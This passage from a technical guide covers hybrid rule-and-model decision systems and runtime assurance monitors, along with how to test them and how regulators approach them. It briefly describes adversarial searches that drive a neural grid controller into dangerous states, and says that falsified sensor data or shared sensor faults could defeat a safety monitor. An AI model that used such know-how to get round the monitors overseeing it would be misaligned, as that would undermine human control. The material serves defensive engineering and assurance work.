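They then searched for states in which the network would give a dangerous command, using the network's own internals to nudge ordinary states in harmful directions. From 100,000 starting states, the search found eight dangerous ones in the first version of the grid, six in the second and five in the third. All 19 led to a voltage violation when the neural network ran alone, but none did with the switch.

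Ordinary testing did not reveal the problem. In 100 random runs of each version, the network brought the voltage to its target faster than the fallback did, and the switch never fired. At a rate of eight failures in 100,000, a team would need about 12,500 random tests to expect one failure, but an adversary with access to the network can search for failures directly.

The switch withstood these attacks because its condition doesn't depend on why the network gave a bad command. However, the simulations started in the dangerous states, so the switch had accurate information about the grid. An attacker who falsified the measurements the switch relies on could defeat it. Damare and colleagues also leave noise and other uncertainty in the grid's behaviour to future work.

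As in the rover experiment, the researchers retrained the network while the fallback was in control. When the fallback kept control for longer, the retrained networks were safe in all the dangerous states the search had found. With the shortest takeovers, some of those states still caused failures.

### Overloading the costly layer

The layer that handles the hardest cases usually has the least capacity. Suppose a bank's analysts can review 500 payments a day and normally receive 400. Fraudsters then start sending 1,000 payments a day designed to look borderline, so the analysts receive 1,400. If the system approves whatever they don't reach, and they choose at random, about 64% of the fraudsters' payments go through without review. If the system holds those payments instead, the backlog grows by 900 a day, and honest customers have to wait.

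The default should not become more lenient when the queue is full, since that would reward whoever filled it. Limiting how many cases each source can send for review also helps. If the 1,000 payments came from 20 accounts, a limit of five reviews per account would cut them to 100, which the analysts could handle. The system would hold or refuse the rest. The analysts should start with the cases that could cause the largest losses, because an adversary can easily produce many small ones. An overloaded language model needs the same protections, and its owner also needs a spending limit.

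Cautious rules can overload people even when no adversary is involved. According to GAO, financial institutions filed roughly 167 million reports of large cash transactions in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, or about 46,000 a day. GAO says changing the reporting threshold is one way to reduce the number of unused reports.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the department was working on higher reporting thresholds that would take account of how long a bank has known its customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026). A higher threshold would reduce the number of reports, but it would also let people move more cash in each unreported deposit. Considering the length of the relationship would limit how many people could exploit the change, because faking ten years as a customer is much harder than keeping a deposit to $9,900. It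 would also make old accounts more valuable to criminals, so banks would need to watch for long-standing customers whose behaviour suddenly changes.

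## Testing the handoff and judging the evidence

Defences against adversaries work only if the thresholds, checks and fallbacks behave as intended, so the team has to test them. It makes sense to test the parts before the whole, because a fault is easier to trace in a single part. If a later test leads the team to move the boundary, they have to repeat the earlier tests, because each layer now receives different cases.

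### Each layer on the cases it will receive

The team runs the gate over fresh labelled cases, then scores each layer only on the cases that reach it. The merchant in the earlier example would test the under-$10 rule on small payments from cards that aren't on the stolen list, and the model on payments that neither rule decides. The test cases should be more recent than the ones the team learned from. If the team wrote the rules from January's payments, it should test them on February's, because another sample from January would share whatever was unusual about that month.

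The team should test the exact model that will run in the live system. Engineers often convert a trained model into a smaller or faster version, and the conversion can change some of its answers. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report on neural networks in aircraft, therefore ask for evidence of performance before and after the conversion.

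A good result gives each layer's error rate on cases like those in the sample. Customers and fraudsters may behave differently next month, and a rule that applied to only a few test cases is still largely untested.

### The gate

With a rule-based gate, the written policy determines which layer should decide each case. The team can list the expected destinations for a few hundred invented cases, including some with blank fields, foreign currencies and impossible values, and compare the list with the system's log. The team can also replay a million past cases, because checking where they went doesn't require knowing the correct decision in each case. Someone who didn't program the gate should work out the expected destinations. Otherwise, the same misreading of the policy could appear in both the gate and the test.

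Checking only the final answers can miss a broken gate, like the bug at Meta that sent rule cases to the model.

When a gate uses a confidence score, no case has a correct destination, so the team has to compare the gate's results with those from escalating the same number of cases at random. For a monitor, the team should count late takeovers and unnecessary ones separately.

A rule-based gate that passes every test follows its written condition, but the condition itself may be a poor one.

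### Cases just either side of the boundary

The merchant's rule accepts payments under $10, so testers should try $9.99, $10.00 and $10.01. A payment of exactly $10.00 should go to the model, but a programmer who wrote "at most" instead of "under" would send it to the rule. Rounding or currency conversion can cause the same mistake.

Checking cases near the boundary can also show that it is in the wrong place, which the rule's average precision can hide. Suppose the rule accepts 12,000 payments in a month and 60 of them are fraudulent, so its precision is 99.5%. Of the 500 payments between $9 and $10, 20 are fraudulent. The model, running in shadow mode, would have missed five of those frauds and declined ten legitimate payments, making 15 errors to the rule's 20. Lowering the limit from $10 to $9 would therefore reduce errors by five.

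Engineers can test a monitor the same way. The car in the braking example needs 35 metres to stop from 20 m/s. A tester can start a simulated car 36 metres from the wall, check that the fallback takes over in time, and repeat the test at other speeds and with errors in the sensor readings.

A system that passes these tests can still fail between the tested points. In the microgrid experiment, testers choosing states by hand would probably have missed all the dangerous ones, so a high-risk system also needs an automated search for failures.

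### The whole system

Next, the team replays past cases through the whole system, including the vetoes, the defaults and any lists that one rule writes and another reads. In the merchant's system, combining the two layers' error rates from the separate tests gives an expected error rate of 1.6%. If the replay gives 2.5%, the parts are affecting each other in a way the separate tests missed.

The team should also run the model alone and the best readable tree or rule list alone on the same cases. If the hybrid is both less accurate and less readable than the tree or rule list, there is no reason to use it.

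Parts that work separately may not work together, as with the two braking systems in the car that crashed in Tempe.

Neither a replay nor a trial in shadow mode can show how people will react. A fraudster may try again with a smaller amount after a refusal, and analysts may become less careful when they receive more alerts.

### Breaking each layer on purpose

In the last group of tests, the team switches off the model, delays its answer past the time limit, empties the list of stolen cards, and fills the review queue. Each time, the team checks that the right default takes over, someone receives an alert, and the system recovers without losing or repeating a decision.

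A model that keeps running but gives bad answers is harder to test for. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, warns that engineers may be unable to identify all the ways a learned model can misbehave. They can partly get round this by replacing the model during tests with a small program that always returns the most harmful answer available. If the vetoes and the fallback still prevent serious harm, it matters less why a real model might give that answer.

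The fallback needs its own tests. In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, NASA's preliminary recommendations on the subject, Brat and Pai (2023) say engineers should verify that the fallback works from every state in which the monitor might call on it. They also say the monitor and the fallback should survive whatever made the primary controller fail. Disabling only the controller can't test this, so the tester also has to cut the power supply or corrupt the sensor that the controller shares with them.

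These tests cover only the failures that somebody thought of, and usually only one or two at a time.

### How much a clean test can prove

If a system's true error rate is $p$ and the test cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$
(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.
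$$

If the true rate were any higher, a clean run of this length would happen less than one time in 20.

| Cases tested | Upper bound with no errors | Upper bound with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% |

The approximation $3/n$ is poor for very small samples. It gives 30% for ten cases, while the exact formula gives 26%.

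The merchant's stolen-card rule was right on nine of the ten payments it flagged, so its true precision could be as low as 61%. Microsoft's system for resolving network faults can lock in a sequence of actions after ten successful runs and replace the model with rules after 50. Those runs alone can't rule out failure rates of up to 26% and 5.8%, so the system also has to rely on its other conditions, such as human review.

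A large test can still contain very little evidence about a particular rule. If the rule decided only 30 of 3,000 cases, all handled without an error, the upper bound on its error rate is 9.5%, not the 0.1% that 3,000 cases would support. The cases also have to be independent. Three thousand video frames from ten landings are closer to ten cases than to 3,000, because the weather, the runway and the camera stay nearly the same throughout each landing.

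Repeated testing weakens the evidence too. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a model, each with an error rate that gives it a 5% chance of a clean test. If the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one version passes by luck. The reviewer should ask how many versions the team tried, and whether it retested on the same cases after fixing errors.

### Why testing can't reach one in a billion

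FAA guidance for large passenger aircraft sets the acceptable probability of a catastrophic failure at about one in a billion per flight hour or less. By the formula above, testing would have to cover three billion flight hours without a failure to demonstrate that rate. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years. Any change to the model could make the earlier hours irrelevant, and the FAA expects new safety evidence for every new version. Simulation is faster, but an error in the simulator could hide the same failure in every run.

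Runtime assurance, in which a monitor can hand control to a verified fallback, moves most of the burden of proof away from the model. Let $f$ be the number of dangerous commands the model gives per hour, $q$ the probability that the monitor and fallback fail to deal with one, and $g$ the number of accidents per hour that the monitor and fallback cause themselves. The accident rate is then

$$
f q + g.
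$$

If 3,000 clean hours support a value of 0.001 for $f$, then $q$ has to be below one in a million. Showing that by testing alone would take about three million successful takeovers. But a monitor that compares a distance with a threshold is simple enough that engineers can prove its logic correct, and they can use records of similar parts to calculate how often its hardware fails.

A proof does not cover failures that break its assumptions. Suppose one in 100 of the model's dangerous commands comes from a sensor fault that also makes the monitor miss the command. Then $q$ is at least 0.01, and the accident rate could be one per 100,000 hours, 10,000 times the target, even if the engineers have proved the monitor's logic correct.

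Unnecessary takeovers also add to the crash rate. If the fallback takes over unnecessarily once in 1,000 hours, and one in 10,000 of those takeovers causes a crash, $g$ alone is 100 times the target.

### What NASA and the ASTM standard ask for

Brat and Pai recommend that the monitor be simpler than the system it watches and that engineers hold it to at least as high a standard of assurance. They also recommend checking that the conditions assumed during design match the conditions of use. A monitor designed for dry-road braking would fail that check on a wet road. They want the system to record the monitor's data so that investigators can study incidents and look for early signs of trouble.

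They compared their recommendations with ASTM F3269-21, an industry standard from November 2021 on using runtime assurance to limit the behaviour of complex aircraft functions. The recommendations mostly match the standard, which requires trustworthy inputs for the monitor, a recovery function that is ready when the system selects it, and exactly one source of commands at any time.

The ASTM standard and Brat and Pai differ on how much evidence the model itself needs. The standard supports runtime assurance for functions that have not gone through the traditional development checks, although it warns designers not to use it to make up for poor design. Brat and Pai would keep the usual obligations for the model, as a second line of defence. The formula supports their view. If nobody knows how often the model gives dangerous commands, $f$ could be one per hour or more, and the monitor and fallback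 would have to reach one in a billion by themselves.

Brat and Pai also suggest that a more safety-critical monitor may be allowed more false alarms. The F-16's ground-collision system is a reason for caution, because pilots can switch off a monitor they no longer trust.

### Where the regulators stand

Aviation engineers normally trace each part of a program to a requirement, and each requirement to something the aircraft must do. In its roadmap, the FAA acknowledges that nobody can do this for the thousands of weights in a neural network. The agency plans to gain experience with uses where a failure would do little harm before moving to more critical ones. It also separates models that stay fixed in service from those that keep learning, and treats the second group as a subject for research.

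The roadmap lists runtime assurance among its research topics, with three open questions: whether the engineers designed the monitoring correctly, how confident anyone can be that the backup guarantees safety, and why, if it does, the backup isn't in charge all the time. In many systems, the backup isn't always in charge because it can keep the machine safe but can't do what the machine is for. For example, an aircraft circling clear of terrain is safe but doesn't get passengers to their destination.

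In 2024, the FAA thought internationally agreed methods for assuring highly critical fixed models might be possible between 2027 and 2029. Two technical reports published in 2026 show how much work remains. One of them, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, reviews existing methods, including runtime assurance, and calls for new standards and certification processes designed for AI.

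The other report tries out a safety argument on a hypothetical system. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, imagine neural networks that use images from three cameras to help keep an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. They assign the system to level A, the most demanding of aviation's five levels of design assurance. Their argument has to establish three properties:

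- **Intent:** the requirements describe what people actually want the system to do.
- **Correctness:** the system meets those requirements in foreseeable conditions.
- **Innocuity:** nothing else the system does causes unacceptable harm.

The FAA considers innocuity the hardest of these to establish for AI. Test cases based on the requirements are poorly suited to finding behaviour that the requirements don't cover. The researchers, most of them at GE Aerospace, call their results promising but say the method needs more work. The FAA sponsored the study, but it is not FAA policy.

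The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants the amount of evidence to depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the system. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) applies this to AI tools that aviation organisations use in their work. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does need qualification if a safety-related activity relies on the output without such a check. The same reasoning suits a handoff, where a model needs stronger evidence if its answers are final than if they all go through a reliable check. EASA adds that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough alone, and asks whether the person's role is realistic when something goes wrong.

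Much of EASA's framework is still in draft. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal would apply them to individual areas of aviation in 2026. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of the third issue of its technical guidance, with comments open until 12 August. The draft adds systems that operate with no human present, and it covers symbolic AI as well as reinforcement learning, so readable rules may fall within its scope.

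Manufacturers that sell in both the United States and Europe can't yet count on using the same evidence in both markets. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) describes the American and European approaches as complementary but different. There is also no agreement on how much evidence is enough. Agogino and colleagues list the kinds of evidence that a learned component needs, but leave the question of how much to later work.

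### Who gets a readable decision

A system can pass all these tests and still give readable decisions mostly to one group of people. In the earlier COMPAS example, none of the three rules applies to anyone under 24, so the random forest decides every case in that age group.

Jabbar Zare and colleagues propose a measure of this inequality. A group's interpretability coverage is the share of its members whose cases the rules decide. Interpretability coverage disparity is the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest coverage:

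$$
\text{disparity} = \max_{p} C_p - \min_{p} C_p,
$$

where $C_p$ is the coverage of group $p$. If the rules decide 70% of men's cases and 40% of women's, the disparity is 0.30. At 1.0, the rules decide every case in one group and none in another.

Individuals can also be unlucky. Several hybrids may be about equally accurate and yet send the same person to different layers. If $F(x)$ is the share of those hybrids in which the rules decide person $x$, the person's assignment arbitrariness is

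$$
1 - 2\left|F(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.
$$

It is 0 if every hybrid sends the person to the same layer, 0.2 if nine out of ten do, and 1 if they split evenly.

The researchers tested Hybrid Rule Sets, Companion Rule Lists and both versions of HybridCORELS on the COMPAS, census and employment data. They trained 10,010 hybrids per method on resampled data, grouped the distinct ones by coverage, and kept those whose accuracy was within about 1% of the best in their group. They then measured disparities by age, gender and race on test data.

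Disparities appeared in nearly every setting and sometimes came close to 1.0. With Hybrid Rule Sets on COMPAS, African-American defendants generally had lower coverage than the other racial groups. Disparities were usually largest when the rules decided between 25% and 75% of cases. That pattern was statistically significant in 29 of the 36 combinations of method, dataset and attribute, and in 34 when the researchers allowed a 5% difference in accuracy. Arbitrariness was also highest in the 25% to 75% range.

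Arithmetic explains part of the pattern. With two equal-sized groups and 10% overall coverage, the disparity can't exceed 0.2, which occurs when the rules decide 20% of one group's cases and none of the other's. At 50% coverage, it can reach 1.0. Designers who choose mid-range coverage therefore have the most reason to check for disparities.

To remedy this, the researchers changed HybridCORELS to reject any rule list with a disparity above 0.05 on the training data. This greatly reduced disparities on the test data, with little change in accuracy and at most a few more rules. It also often reduced differences between groups in the predictions. In one comparison on COMPAS with high rule coverage, the share of actual reoffenders identified differed between men and women by an average of about 0.25 when the limit was 0.25, and about 0.18 when it was 0.05. The limit did little to reduce arbitrariness,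 and the researchers leave groups defined by more than one attribute, such as young women, to future work.

A team can measure disparity without knowing the correct decisions, so large samples are easy to collect. Gaps between small groups still need careful interpretation. If two groups of 50 people both have a true coverage of 50%, their measured coverage could easily differ by ten percentage points by chance.

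### Whether a readable decision is always better

Equal coverage does not guarantee equal treatment. In this invented example, a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups.

| Decision | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules approve | 500 | 100 |
| Rules refuse | 0 | 400 |
| Model approves | 100 | 500 |
| Model refuses | 400 | 0 |

The lender approves 60% of applicants in each group, and the rules decide half of the cases in each, so the disparity in coverage is zero. But the rules make all of the refusals in group B and none in group A, so only the refused applicants in group B can read the rule responsible. People rarely need to challenge an approval, so a reviewer should also compare coverage among refusals alone.

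Group B may be no better off, because a designer who values readability may have kept a rule that makes more mistakes than the model would. Suppose the rules wrongly refused 80 people in group B, while the model wrongly refused 40 in group A. If half of those 80 people appeal successfully, 40 wrong refusals remain. If only one in ten succeeds in group A, because it is hard to argue with a score, 36 remain. Readability then makes up for most of the rules' extra mistakes, but only because so many people appealed. The more accurate layer would better serve those who lack the time, money or confidence to appeal.

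A crude rule can also ignore facts that would have helped someone, as Robodebt's income averaging did. Jabbar Zare and colleagues leave open whether higher coverage for disadvantaged groups helps people understand decisions, and plan user studies to find out.

Equalising coverage is therefore a sensible default when the rules and the model are about equally accurate for each group. If they aren't, the reviewer needs error rates for each group in each layer before deciding which group is better off.

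### What a reviewer should ask to see

Agogino and colleagues define evidence as a record from a system's development or use together with a verifiable factual statement. Neither a test report nor a statement meets that definition on its own. The reviewer can use this table to ask for both the record and the statement.

| Ask to see | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| What the system decides, what it must not decide, and who is responsible for it | Nobody can name a case outside its limits |
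| The exact gate condition, every rule in order, and each rule's owner and purpose | Staff keep a rule because they are afraid to remove it |
| Error rates for each rule and for the model on the residual, with sample sizes and upper bounds | One average for the model on all cases |
| Results for the model alone and for the best readable system alone | The hybrid beats neither |
| A replay of past decisions that the reviewer picks | The log doesn't record which layer decided |
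| Tests just either side of each threshold, and a search for failures | Only typical cases |
| Results with each layer switched off, late or giving the worst possible answer | The team says that a layer has never failed |
| For a monitor, the assumptions behind its proof and every part it shares with the controller | One sensor fault can mislead both |
| Coverage, errors and refusals for each group in each layer | Only the overall coverage |
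| Attempts by testers to get round the rules and the gate | The only defence is that the thresholds are secret |
| Results of random audits since release, and who can suspend a rule | Labels come only from cases that the system flagged |
| Every change to the rules, model or data since the last full test | The tested version is not the one in use |
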